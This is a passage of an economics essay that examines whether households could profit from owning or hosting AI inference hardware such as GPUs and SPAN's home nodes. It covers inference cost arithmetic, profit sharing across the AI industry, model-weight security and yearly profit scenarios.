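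Returns on capital could also fall, as they usually have when people accumulated more of it. Trammell and Patel explain why with an example: a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. In one case in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), automation raises output and the capital stock but lowers the return on investment. Households with little capital still live mainly on wages and transfers.

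Growiec and colleagues would probably answer that full automation removes this limit, because AI can operate each new machine as soon as a factory builds it. Their formula supports this. With the same values as before and the amount of equipment held fixed, the return on an extra unit of capital rises about fivefold as capital's share goes from 40% to 90%, then levels off.

But that result is about equipment in general, and GPUs are only one kind. If manufacturers build chips faster than utilities build power plants, some chips will sit idle, and the owners of power plants will earn the high returns. GPUs also lose value quickly. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Albrecht (2026) separates how easily machines replace workers from how fast equipment wears out, which matters a great deal for GPUs. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that GPUs lose 30% of their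 value each year, so a $10,000 machine would be worth $7,000 after one year and $4,900 after two. The first $3,000 it earned would only make up for the first year's loss.

### Which layer of the AI industry gets the profit?

Growiec and colleagues assume that each input earns roughly what it contributes, and they leave market power out of the model. But market power may be the most important factor in deciding what to own. Korinek and Lockwood distinguish the normal return on capital, which is just enough to make an investment worthwhile, from rents, which are anything above that. Rents go to companies that control something others can't easily copy. Anyone with the money can buy a GPU, so competition should push its owner's return toward the normal level.

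*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) assumes that, as the industry develops, the profits from AI will go to model developers. Many companies can rent similar chips, but a trained model and a trusted brand are much harder to reproduce, so developers can charge well above the cost of inference.

Figures from 2026 are mixed on whether model developers or their suppliers profit most from AI. Nishball and colleagues, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, think suppliers of chips, power and memory captured the value from 2023 to 2025, and that model developers then took over. They put Anthropic's gross margin on inference, the share of sales left after the cost of running the models, at over 70% by May, up from 38% earlier in the year. In August, the investment firm Apollo (2026) reported nearly the opposite, with average profit margins of −59% for OpenAI and Anthropic, rising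 to 41% for the suppliers furthest from the end user. Both could be right, because a developer can keep 70 cents of each dollar of sales after running its models and then spend more than a dollar on training and staff. Apollo's chief economist concludes that investors in the developers are currently paying for the suppliers' profits, which could shrink if those investors lose patience.

The chip designer's profits require less guesswork. In the three months to late October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and operating income of $77.5 billion. Its gross margin was 74.8%, meaning that about three-quarters of what customers paid was above the cost of the products. A household that buys a GPU therefore pays Nvidia much of the profit from scarce computing upfront, in the purchase price.

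Companies that only run other people's models have found it hard to make money. *From Ideas to Actions* (2026) identifies eight profitable sellers of inference, none of which is an independent company with inference as its main business. Of six companies that run openly published models on rented GPUs, five were losing money. A household that owned its GPU would save the rent but would have to compete with these companies for customers. Nishball and colleagues are more optimistic, reporting wider margins at independent inference providers such as Fireworks and Baseten. They also report that the price of a one-year rental contract for Nvidia's H100, an older data center GPU, had risen 40% from its low in October 2025. The shortage behind that rise benefited people who already owned H100s, but anyone who buys a machine during a shortage will probably pay more for it.

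If many households added machines and computing became cheaper, much of the benefit might go to others. In the economic model from *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), cheaper computing always raises the AI developer's profit and benefits consumers. But it can hurt the firms that build products on the developer's AI model, since the developer may respond by charging them more.

The largest gains may fall outside the AI industry. Trammell and Patel note that most of the growth from railroads went to people who shipped goods, and little to the railroads' owners. Land and other natural resources could also become more valuable, but they earn only about 5% of the world's income, and Trammell and Patel expect that share to take a long time to rise much. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) gives the example of a model that helps to develop a successful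 drug. The model's developer might receive only its usual token fees, or it might also get royalties or a stake in the drug, depending partly on who controls the other things needed to bring the drug to market.

Growiec and colleagues can reasonably reply that their claim is about the long run. They accept that AI software's share of income may soar before the shortage of equipment brings it down. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes a different long run, in which AI is "artificial labour" that does people's work but that owners can accumulate like capital. This labor earns its own income, which grows as automation advances. Ownership would still decide who was rich in such an economy, but people would need to own the AI systems as well as the hardware. A stake in companies throughout the industry, along with other kinds of capital, would pay off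 under either theory, while a GPU would pay off only if hardware stayed scarce.

### If some work still needs people

The 90% case assumes that AI can do all essential work. If it can't, human work keeps a stable share of income in the same model. Trammell and Patel think labor's share could even rise if people remained the bottleneck for some important goods and services. Spreading capital would still reduce inequality, but capital would be a smaller part of most people's income.

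A stable labor share would not protect every worker. Growiec and colleagues expect pay to rise for people whose tasks are essential and hard to automate. Those whose jobs AI can do entirely would earn no more than it costs to have AI do the same work. The commercial translator could earn just a few dollars for a long document. In the model, displaced workers move into jobs that AI can't do, but the translator may not be able to become a nurse.

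An equal handout of capital would not replace much of the translator's lost wages. In the example of ten households, where capital earns 40% of income, a household that loses its wage loses 6% of total income. If the government hands out a fifth of the capital equally, that household gains only about half of 1% of total income. The eight other households that started with the same holdings gain the same amount each, even though they kept their wages.

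Supporters of wider ownership could reply that partial automation may be only a stage on the way to full automation, and that waiting would be risky. Korinek and Lockwood list universal basic capital among the measures to take before wages shrink, since insurance does little for people who get it after the loss.

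## Can small machines run AI as cheaply as large data centers?

An inference machine is profitable only if it can produce tokens at a price customers will accept, and data centers largely set that price. A small machine can come close to it when running a small model for many users at once, but usually not when running the largest models. In 2026 benchmarks, a rack of 72 linked GPUs had a cost per token as low as a quarter of that of an ordinary server with similar GPUs, while serving about 1,000 users at a time instead of 20. Electricity prices and construction costs affect the cost per token much less.

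### Where the cost of a token comes from

To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory and do about two arithmetic operations with each weight. It can do both at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long a step takes. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time for one step on one chip as

$$t = \max\left(\frac{pN}{B},\ \frac{2Nb}{C}\right)$$

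where $N$ is the number of weights, $p$ the bytes per weight, $B$ the bytes the chip reads per second and $C$ the operations it does per second. The batch size, $b$, is the number of users the chip serves in the same step. Each of them gets one token per step, so a token uses $t/b$ seconds of the chip's time. Only the arithmetic grows with the number of users. The chip reads the weights once per step for all of them.

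The model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. An H100, which rents for $2 an hour, can read 3.3 terabytes and do about $10^{15}$ operations per second. With one user, reading the weights takes 4.8 milliseconds for each token and the arithmetic takes 0.016 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units sit idle more than 99% of the time. The chip produces about 206 tokens per second, and a million tokens cost $2.69.

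With 64 users, the reading still takes 4.8 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 1 millisecond. Every user gets tokens as fast as before, but the chip now produces 13,200 tokens per second, and a million tokens cost 4 cents. The cost per token keeps falling up to about 300 users, where the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Beyond that, a larger batch slows everyone down without reducing the cost further.

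Real machines gain less than this. In *SnowballCost*, Feng, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran a model with 7 billion weights on four A800 GPUs. For answers of about 2,000 tokens, total output rose from 175 tokens per second with one user to 7,380 with 64 users, a 42-fold gain. At $2 per GPU-hour, the cost of a million tokens would fall from $12.68 to $0.30. Each user's speed dropped to about 115 tokens per second. For answers of 32,000 tokens, the gain in total output was only 22.5-fold.

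Data centers lose some of their advantage on very long texts because of the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for all the text so far, which the GPUs have to reread for every new token. Users share the model's weights, but each has a separate cache. In Erdil's example, the model Mistral Large 2 stores about 360 kilobytes per token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens has a cache of 36 gigabytes, compared with 244 gigabytes for the weights. With more than seven such conversations at once, the GPUs spend more time reading caches than weights, and reading the caches costs about $6 per million tokens however many users there are.

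The saving depends on how many users share a GPU, not on where it is. A GPU in a garage that serves 64 customers gets the same saving as one in a data center serving as many, but a translator who buys a GPU for her own use pays the one-user cost.

### Why the largest models need many linked chips

Many of the largest models are "mixtures of experts", in which most of the weights belong to separate blocks called experts and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with openly published weights, uses 8 of the 256 experts in a layer for each token. Each token therefore takes little computation, but different users' tokens are hard to batch because they use different experts.

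Erdil's formula for the share of expert weights that a chip reads in one step is $1-(1-1/s)^b$, where $b$ is the number of users served at once and one in $s$ experts is active, chosen at random. With $s = 32$, serving one user requires reading 3% of the expert weights, and serving 64 users requires reading 87%. That is 28 times as much reading for 64 times as many users, so the reading per user falls only 2.3-fold. With 1,000 users, the chips read practically all the expert weights, but the reading per user falls 31-fold. A machine that handles dozens of requests at once therefore saves far less on these weights than one that handles a thousand.

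A thousand users' caches and the model's weights need far more memory than most servers have, so DeepSeek spread the experts over many servers. According to the company's account of its system in early 2025, one copy of the model for producing tokens ran on 18 servers with eight GPUs each. Each GPU held only a few experts and received tokens for them from users across all 18 servers. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* describes this "expert parallelism" as a way to raise the batch size. The Decoder reports that each server produced about 14,800 output tokens per second. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, that is 30 cents per million tokens, for a model nearly a hundred times the size of the one Feng and colleagues tested.

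The GPUs have to exchange results in every layer, so this works only with fast links. In Erdil's figures, an H100 can send 450 gigabytes per second to another GPU in the same server but only 50 to one in another server. Nvidia's newer NVL72 racks connect 72 GPUs with links of the faster kind. The research firm SemiAnalysis benchmarks such racks against ordinary servers, based on what a hyperscaler would pay to own the chips in July 2026. The table combines results from the firm's *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar* and *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*.

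| Model and speed | Ordinary server, cost per million tokens | 72-GPU rack, cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, 54 tokens per second per user | $0.59 (H100) | $0.082 (GB200) |
| GLM 5, lowest speed compared | $0.242 (B300) | $0.061 (GB300) |
| GLM 5, highest speed compared | $0.491 (B300) | $0.364 (GB300) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 200 tokens per second per user | $1.41 (B300) | $2.10 (GB300) |

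The first row overstates the value of the links because the GB200 is also a newer chip than the H100. The second row is a better guide because the B300 and GB300 belong to the same generation. In that comparison, the rack was four times cheaper and served about 1,010 requests at once, while the server handled about 20.

The rack's advantage shrinks when customers want faster answers, because it has to serve fewer people to give each of them more speed. In the GLM 5 test at the highest speed, the rack handled only about 81 requests and cost a quarter less than the server. For DeepSeek V4 Pro at 200 tokens per second, the server was cheaper. The rack's cost per token also rises when it is nearly empty. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* reports that a GB200 rack produces a million tokens for 5.8 cents with about 1,200 requests and for 70.5 cents with 27.

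A home node would do worse than these servers on a very large model. The RTX PRO 6000 cards in SPAN's XFRA node have no dedicated links to one another and exchange data through ordinary expansion slots, at about 64 gigabytes per second. The node's memory is also a limit. Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion weights, would take up 1,400 of the node's 1,536 gigabytes even at half a byte per weight, leaving little space for users' caches. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, would leave nearly half the memory free.

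### Splitting one model across many homes

If a model is too big for one home machine, several homes could each hold a part of it. Petals, which researchers launched in 2022, did this with volunteers' GPUs over the internet. A model's layers run one after another, so each volunteer's machine held a few consecutive layers, ran them and sent the results to the next machine.

Petals produced about one token per second running BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights. Later versions reached up to 6 tokens per second with Llama 2, which has 70 billion weights, and 4 with the larger Falcon. For Llama 3 70B, which is similar to Llama 2, Erdil calculates that a data center balancing cost against speed would use seven H100s and give each user about 107 tokens per second.

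The delay between homes explains most of this gap. If a model spans four homes and each transfer takes 40 milliseconds, each token needs 160 milliseconds for the round trip, and the next token can't start until the previous one is finished. This limits the model to about 6 tokens per second, even with infinitely fast GPUs. Faster broadband helps little, because the intermediate results for one token are small and most of the delay is travel time.

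Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together, would produce more tokens per trip through the chain of machines. By Erdil's formula, a draft of five tokens that each have an 80% chance of acceptance yields about 3.4 tokens per trip, so 6 tokens per second could become 20. Parallax, a successor that the company Gradient released in 2025, also splits models by layer and tries to choose the fastest chain of machines for each request, which can shorten the trip but not eliminate it.

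A network that is slow for each user may still have a respectable total output, because while one home processes one user's token, the others can work on other users' tokens. Someone who wants a thousand documents summarized by morning would not mind 6 tokens per second for each. But for anything a person reads as it appears, or for software agents that take hundreds of steps, it makes more sense to run a smaller model entirely within each home.

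### Hardware prices, electricity and repairs

Large buyers pay less for chips and for financing. Epoch AI, the research group that published Erdil's paper, models a one-gigawatt data center in which each dollar spent on servers costs 24 cents a year, equivalent to repaying it over five years at about 6% interest. A household that borrowed at 12% would pay 28 cents a year. If it also paid 20% more for the machine, it would pay 33 cents a year for hardware that costs the data center 24 cents.

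Large buyers can also get better chips. SemiAnalysis puts a hyperscaler's cost of owning an RTX PRO 6000 at 68 cents an hour, and a B200, one of Nvidia's main data center GPUs, at $1.73. The B200 costs two and a half times as much but reads its memory about five times as fast (8 terabytes per second against 1.6), so it does about twice as much work per dollar when memory speed is the bottleneck. A home could in principle house one, but Nvidia sells the B200 mainly in eight-GPU servers that use more power than an XFRA node.

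Electricity is a fairly small part of the cost of running AI. Epoch AI's data center costs $8.5 million per megawatt a year, of which electricity is $590,000, or 7%. That figure is based on a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, use of 71% of the center's power capacity, and 14% extra for cooling and other overhead. At a residential price of 17 cents, electricity would cost $1.2 million, raising the total cost by only about 7%. The power price matters more for cheaper or older chips, because their owners spend less on hardware per kilowatt.

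Utilization has a much bigger effect. A GPU that costs 68 cents an hour to own costs 72 cents per hour of paid work if it is busy 95% of the time, and $2.27 if it is busy 30% of the time. On the day DeepSeek described, it used 278 servers at the peak and 226.75 on average, or 82% of the peak. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek moved idle servers to research and training at night, but a household has no such work for its idle GPU.

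Demand also varies more, relative to its average, at small sites. If requests arrive at random and a machine handles four at a time on average, the number typically varies by two, or half the average. For a system that handles 1,000, it varies by about 32, or 3%. The small machine must therefore turn customers away more often or keep more capacity idle. SPAN avoids much of this by treating its nodes as one fleet. MCJ, an investor in SPAN, reports utilization of over 95% for the early nodes in the introduction to *Turning Unused Home Power into a Controllable Resource with SPAN* (2026), an interview with SPAN's chief executive, Arch Rao. That is excellent if it lasts, but a few machines should be easy to keep busy during a chip shortage.

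Caching is harder for a fleet of machines in separate homes. DeepSeek took 56.3% of its input tokens from a cache of text it had already processed, which avoided much of the reprocessing. To do the same, SPAN would have to send each customer's follow-up request back to the home that handled the first one, or copy the cache to another home.

Repairs are a serious cost for a small machine but perhaps not for an XFRA node. At SemiAnalysis's hyperscaler prices, 16 RTX PRO 6000s cost about $95,000 a year to own, so a $300 technician visit adds 0.3%. For the couple whose $10,000 machine brings in $2,000 a year, the same visit takes 15% of a year's income. Both also lose revenue while they wait for the technician, whereas a data center keeps staff and spare parts on site.

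Power cuts also disrupt home nodes more than data centers, which typically have generators. According to SPAN's *Introducing XFRA*, a node has a 15-kilowatt-hour battery, which could run it at full power for 72 minutes if the family used no electricity. SPAN can move one house's jobs elsewhere, but a neighborhood outage would stop many nodes at once, and the company would need enough free capacity in other places to run their jobs.

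### Does SPAN's $3 million per megawatt include the chips?

Rao told Latitude Media that a 100-megawatt data center costs more than $15 million per megawatt and that SPAN can supply the same computing capacity for $3 million per megawatt. Almost certainly neither figure includes GPUs, though Latitude Media does not specify.

Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* puts the cost of a bare data center shell at $8 million to $14 million per megawatt. GPUs and servers bring the total to between $21 million and $31 million. The property firm Cushman & Wakefield puts the 2026 average without chips at $17.6 million, according to IB Interview Questions, a training site for bankers. Rao's $15 million fits a building without chips but is too low for a finished AI data center.

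SPAN's own figure of $3 million per megawatt appears to exclude the GPUs. At 16 GPUs and 12.5 kilowatts per node, a megawatt of nodes has 1,280 GPUs. If $3 million paid for everything, it would come to $2,344 per GPU, including its share of the battery, cooling, processors and installation. But owning one of these GPUs costs even a hyperscaler about $6,000 a year, or $7.6 million a year for a megawatt of nodes. Without the GPUs, $3 million per megawatt is $37,500 per house, which is a believable price for a panel, a battery, a heat pump, a cabinet and their installation.

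Rao's comparison is probably fair, but the fivefold difference excludes the cost of chips. The GPUs cost well over $100,000 per node, which adds at least $8 million per megawatt. With them included, SPAN's total is about $11 million per megawatt, roughly half the $23 million for a data center with the same chips.

The annual saving is smaller still, because buildings last much longer than chips. Epoch AI counts 13 cents a year for each dollar spent on the building. At that rate, spending $12 million less per megawatt saves about $1.6 million a year. Residential electricity costs could offset $600,000 of that. The remaining $1 million is about 12% of Epoch AI's total of $8.5 million, before SPAN pays for repairs or the hosts' discounts.

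SPAN may also have to buy equipment for homes that earn it nothing. Rao told MCJ that every home in a new development would get a free panel and battery, while only about a third would get a node. If the $37,500 has to cover three homes, that leaves $12,500 each, which looks too low. Rao expects revenue from computing to exceed the cost of the system, and it might, but a saving of 12% would not make up for a fourfold disadvantage on the largest models. (Latitude Media also reports that SPAN will own both the computing equipment and the battery, so the family would be left with the panel at most.)

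### What small sites do better

Data center researcher Jonathan Koomey told Scientific American that the benefits of home nodes must outweigh the economies of scale of purpose-built data centers. The most valuable benefit is probably speed, since SPAN expects to install its nodes in months, while a large data center takes years. A customer who can't otherwise get GPUs may pay extra for ones available this year, but the premium should disappear once enough data centers have opened.

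Spare electrical capacity makes this speed possible, but the local transformer can't supply the spare 80 amps to every house at once, so SPAN plans nodes in only a third of the houses. Matching a 100-megawatt data center would take 8,000 nodes, and therefore developments with about 24,000 homes.

Placing machines close to the customer helps with a few kinds of work. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through optical fiber and back. A reader won't notice that delay in a 500-token answer, which takes more than 9 seconds to generate at 54 tokens per second. Small delays are much more annoying in live translation, augmented reality and video games, where a person reacts continuously. Mahadev Satyanarayanan, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, also considers proximity important for these uses.

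Hardware that people already own has the strongest cost advantage because using it requires no new chip. A laptop owner who runs a model in the evening pays only for electricity and some wear. *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, by Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues at Stanford, estimates how much all these machines could add to American AI capacity.

### The Stanford estimate

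Dunnmon and colleagues define "Gross Domestic Intelligence" as intelligence per watt multiplied by the power that AI can use. That power is the smaller of the electricity available and the amount the country's chips can draw. They argue that the US has plenty of good chips but can't connect data centers to the grid fast enough, while laptops already have power.

They first estimate that Americans have 70 million to 80 million computers with chips suited to AI, including about 40 million recent Macs. They assume that each computer can perform 150 trillion operations per second, compared with about 2,000 trillion for each of 14 million data center chips. Seventy million of these computers would then have 37.5% as much raw arithmetic capacity as the data centers, which is the basis for the headline figure of 30% to 40% more inference capacity.

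The second estimate, that output could rise two- to fourfold, also involves a switch to smaller models. At first, a cloud model that uses 22 billion weights per token answers every query. A router, a program that decides where to send each query, then sends the easier ones to a local model that uses 3.6 billion weights per token and so needs about a sixth of the arithmetic. In the group's tests, small models could handle 88.7% of single-turn chat and reasoning queries. If the router identifies 80% of those, it sends 71% of all queries to laptops, and the country can answer 3.2 times as many queries as before.

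Most of that gain comes from the smaller model and doesn't require laptops. If the data centers ran the small model themselves for the same 71% of queries, they could answer about 2.5 times as many queries as before. Adding the laptops raises this to 3.2 times, an increase of about 30%. With a perfect router, data centers alone would reach 3.9 times the original number, more than the 2.6 times that Dunnmon and colleagues calculate for the hybrid system, where the laptops run out of capacity.

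Even the 30% is probably too high, because the estimate is based on arithmetic speed, and a laptop with one user spends most of its time reading from memory. Suppose a laptop reads 150 gigabytes per second and stores each weight in half a byte. For each token, reading 3.6 billion weights takes 12 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.05, so the laptop uses less than 1% of its arithmetic capacity while it writes an answer. It still writes more than 80 tokens per second, which is plenty for its owner, but it can't replace 7.5% of a data center GPU that has hundreds of users.

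Dunnmon and colleagues acknowledge that cloud chips deliver at least 1.4 times as much intelligence per watt as local chips running the same model. Their case for local machines is good, but it depends on using a smaller model and hardware that would otherwise sit idle. In their tests, sending each query to the smallest model that could handle it cut costs by 59%. This would lower the laptop owner's AI bill but would not provide income.

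### Would developers put closed models in private homes?

Everything so far assumes that a home machine can get the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models secret, and these are probably the most valuable things the companies own. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each fits on a one-terabyte drive. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model without paying, remove its safeguards or sell it to a competitor. The developer would also be sending customers' documents to a machine on a stranger's property.

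Rao and Lander describe how SPAN would guard against ordinary theft with locked enclosures, monitoring, seals that show tampering and encrypted communications, and their diagram of a node includes a security camera. But locking a stolen node remotely does not protect the weights if the thief has already copied them.

Hardware-based encryption, usually called confidential computing, gives stronger protection. The weights arrive encrypted, so a homeowner who copied the drive would get useless data. The developer releases the decryption key only after checking a digital signature, made with a secret key inside the processor, which shows that the machine is genuine and runs approved software. The processor then decrypts the weights in a protected area that the machine's owner and operator can't read with ordinary software.

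This protection is much weaker against someone who can open the machine and has unlimited time. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. Using less than $1,000 of equipment, they placed a probe between a server's memory and its processor and recovered secret keys from current Intel and AMD systems, which let them fake the proof that a machine was secure. They showed that the attack also undermines Nvidia's protection for GPUs. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside what their products are meant to prevent. The attack is relevant to XFRA nodes, which stand outdoors and have four AMD server processors each.

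Encryption also can't stop a host from unplugging the node, or hide when the machine is busy and how much data it sends. Developers may still accept some of these risks for some models. Google already offers Gemini on hardware in customers' own data centers, with confidential computing as part of the protection. But those customers are companies and governments with guards, contracts and reputations to lose, and there are far fewer of them than there would be hosts. A developer might place an older or smaller model in homes, because it would lose less if that model were stolen, and keep its newest one in data centers.

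### Which work suits small machines

Chris Lander, who runs XFRA, told Scientific American that the nodes can support "the vast majority of inference compute", including chat, coding and AI agents. The hardware could plausibly do this with open models. The nodes have the best chance of matching large data centers on cost when they run models small enough for one GPU or a few closely connected ones. These models reach an efficient batch with dozens or a few hundred users, and a node in a busy fleet could have that many. Transcription, translation, document search and routine customer questions can use models of this size.

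Jobs without a deadline suit a privately owned machine, because one customer with 64 documents fills a batch as well as 64 simultaneous customers do. The translator could load a week's drafts in the evening and have the machine process them together at close to the 64-user cost. A data center can do the same, so the owner has an advantage only if the hardware is already paid for or the documents shouldn't leave the house.

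Cloud gaming and graphics rendering, which Rao and Lander also list, may suit home nodes better than language models do. Each player sees a different picture, so a data center can't share work among a thousand players the way it shares one reading of a language model's weights among many users. Delay also matters in games. Owners of small machines would earn income from this work, but the amount would depend on how many people play games rather than on how much paid work AI takes over.

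## How much could a household earn from an inference machine?

At late-2026 prices, a household that spent $8,000 on a computer with one gaming GPU could make about $860 a year after tax if customers rented it 80% of the time. The household could lose about $4,200 in the first year if it had few customers and the computer's resale price fell. A node with 16 GPUs would earn more per dollar invested but cost about $300,000. Families that host such a node for a company avoid the financial risk and get about 1% of the node's revenue.

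### The yearly account

The simplest way for a household to sell computing is to rent out the machine by the hour through an online marketplace. Each paid hour brings in the rent, less the platform's cut and the electricity. Internet, repairs and loss of value cost about the same however busy the machine is. Yearly profit before tax is

$$\text{profit} = 8760\,u\,\left[\,r(1-f) - ke\,\right] - M - D$$

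where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, $u$ is utilization, $r$ is the hourly rent for the whole machine and $f$ is the platform's cut. The machine draws $k$ kilowatts and electricity costs $e$ per kilowatt-hour. $M$ is the yearly cost of internet and repairs, and $D$ is the value the machine loses in the year. (The formula leaves out the little power that an idle machine uses.)

The bracket is what the owner keeps from one paid hour. If it is negative, the owner should switch the machine off. If it is positive, the owner breaks even when

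$$u = \frac{M + D}{8760\,\left[\,r(1-f) - ke\,\right]}$$

A result above 100% means the machine loses money even if it is never idle. Tax doesn't change the break-even point, because at that point there is no profit to tax.

### What GPUs cost and what they rent for

The RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, officially costs $2,000, but few people can buy one for that. iXBT's Russian news item *Новая реальность* (2026) reported American prices of $7,000 to $9,000 in September. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* showed that in November the cheapest air-cooled cards still cost at least three times the official price. A household might therefore pay $6,000 for the card and perhaps $2,000 for the rest of the computer.

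The RTX PRO 6000, the card in SPAN's XFRA node, costs $16,000 in Nvidia's store, up 87% from its launch price of $8,565 in March 2025. Peterson (2026), in *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Pricing (November 2026)*, attributes the increase to a shortage of memory chips, which this card uses heavily. The sixteen cards in a node cost $256,000. A node also needs four server processors, three terabytes of memory, liquid cooling and a battery, so $300,000 is probably a low estimate for a private buyer. Komando (2026), in *No, Nvidia won’t pay you $22,000 to put a data center*, values the parts at up to $250,000, which would make sense if SPAN gets a discount.

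Rental prices vary much more than purchase prices. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı 2026) tracks posted prices at 75 providers and reports a median of 72 cents an hour for the RTX 5090 in early November. For the RTX PRO 6000, Peterson found prices from $1.72 an hour at Vast.ai to $5.50 at Microsoft's Azure, with a median of $3.03 across nine providers. Vast.ai is a marketplace where independent owners rent out their machines, so $1.72 is the best guide to what a household could charge. Runpod's *Rent NVIDIA RTX Pro 6000 GPUs from $2.69/hr* lists a similar price, $1.69, for the company's Community Cloud. Azure's customers pay partly for Microsoft's reliability and support, which a household can't offer.

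Customers often pay less than the posted price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge* (2026) reports that in mid-October the median advertised rent for an H100 was $3.53 an hour, while an index of actual transactions was $2.74, 22% lower. Sarı found that customers also get a discount of about 46% on the newest GPUs if they accept that the provider may interrupt the job. A household whose machine shares its power and internet connection with the family may have to accept a similar discount.

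### A good year and a bad year

In the good case, customers rent the machine for 80% of the year at the posted price, and it loses 20% of its value over the year. Because GPUs were scarce in 2026, this loss is smaller than the 30% a year that Trammell and Patel cite. In the bad case, customers rent the machine for 30% of the year at the price for interruptible work, and the shortage ends, which brings the RTX 5090 back down to $2,000 and the RTX PRO 6000 to its launch price.

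The other figures are assumptions. The platform takes 20%, electricity costs 17 cents a kilowatt-hour and the tax rate is 25%. The gaming computer draws 0.75 kilowatts and the node draws 12.5. Repairs cost 2% of the purchase price in the good case and 5% in the bad one.

| First year | RTX 5090, good | RTX 5090, bad | 16-GPU node, good | 16-GPU node, bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $8,000 | $8,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
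| Paid hours | 7,008 | 2,628 | 7,008 | 2,628 |
| Rent per GPU-hour | $0.72 | $0.39 | $1.72 | $0.93 |
| Rent received | $5,046 | $1,025 | $192,860 | $39,105 |
| Platform's cut | −$1,009 | −$205 | −$38,572 | −$7,821 |
| Electricity | −$894 | −$335 | −$14,892 | −$5,585 |
| Internet | −$240 | −$240 | −$1,200 | −$1,200 |
| Repairs | −$160 | −$400 | −$6,000 | −$15,000 |
| Loss of value | −$1,600 | −$4,000 | −$60,000 | −$118,960 |
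| Profit before tax | $1,143 | −$4,155 | $72,196 | −$109,461 |
| Tax | −$286 | $0 | −$18,049 | $0 |
| Profit after tax | $857 | −$4,155 | $54,147 | −$109,461 |
| Break-even utilization | 51% | 287% | 39% | 158% |

The figures for paid hours are the weakest here. Sarı provides indirect evidence about them. In early November, 35% of RTX 5090 listings showed a machine available to rent, compared with 57% for the older RTX 4090 and 15% for the B200, a data center GPU. Listings don't correspond exactly to machines, and the availability of some is unknown. Still, consumer cards seem to sit unrented more often than data center GPUs.

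A machine can lose more in value than it earns in a year. If the gaming card stayed busy at 72 cents an hour but fell back to its official price, the owner would lose $1,257. Under the same conditions, the node would make $13,236 before tax. The drop to the official price can happen only once, so a second bad year would be milder.

Owners who bought before the shortage get a much better return. At the card's official price of $2,000, the whole computer would cost $4,000, and in the good case it would earn back almost half of that every year. According to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), graphics card prices rose 35% in three months. Rents for the RTX PRO 6000 rose only 2.4% between August and November.

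Peterson, who writes for a company that rents out GPUs, calculates that buying an RTX PRO 6000 pays off after 7 to 13 months of continuous use, compared with 27 months for the node in the good case. But Peterson compares the price of the card with the rent a customer would pay. An owner who rents out the card doesn't receive all of that rent, has idle hours, and also needs a computer to run the card.

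The gaming card also takes some work. If the couple from the earlier example bought one with their $10,000 and spent an hour a week installing updates, handling customers' complaints and cleaning out dust, their $857 a year would come to about $16 an hour.

### Does AI computing bring in $4 per kilowatt-hour?

Wells Fargo analyst Praneeth Satish estimates that AI computing can bring in more than $4 per kilowatt-hour (Cohen, 2026, *Sunrun Wants to Turn Your Home Into a Mini Data Center*). The usual ways of earning money from a home battery bring in well under $1 per kilowatt-hour.

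A 12.5-kilowatt node with 16 GPUs would have to earn $50 an hour, or about $3.10 per GPU, to reach the estimate of $4 per kilowatt-hour. At the median posted rent of $3.03 per GPU, it earns $3.88 per kilowatt-hour, so the estimate is about right for a typical cloud company. At the marketplace price of $1.72, it earns $2.20 per kilowatt-hour. The gaming computer, which earns 72 cents an hour and draws 0.75 kilowatts, earns 96 cents per kilowatt-hour.

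All of these figures are revenue, and the comparison with a battery leaves out the cost of the GPUs. In the good case, the node depreciates by 68 cents for each kilowatt-hour it uses. In the bad case, it depreciates by $3.62 and brings in $1.19. Revenue per kilowatt-hour is high mainly because a small amount of electricity runs a lot of expensive hardware. That is useful to a company that can get chips but not power, but a household with spare power is short of chips.

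At the lowest rental prices, electricity can cost more than the owner earns. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* listed RTX 5090s from 13.8 cents an hour. After a 20% marketplace fee, the owner would get 11 cents, while an hour's electricity costs nearly 13 cents at the residential price. Owners with cheap power or their own solar panels might accept that rate, but others would be better off turning the machine off.

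### What the host gets and what the owner gets

In the earlier example, an XFRA host who pays SPAN's flat fee of $150 a month saves $90 a month on electricity and internet. AI Home Building, a weaker source, describes $150 as roughly half of what the average American household pays for the two, which would make the saving about $150 a month. Based on these two estimates, the household would save $1,080 to $1,800 a year and also have backup power.

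In the good case, the node brings in $192,860 a year, and the host's gain equals 0.6% to 0.9% of that. At the median cloud rent, the node would bring in about $340,000, and the host's gain would be at most 0.5% of that. In the bad case, in which SPAN and its investors would lose more than $100,000, the host's gain would be 3% to 5% of a much smaller revenue. Komando reports that SPAN also owns the smart panel, as in a solar lease, so the family would not keep it.

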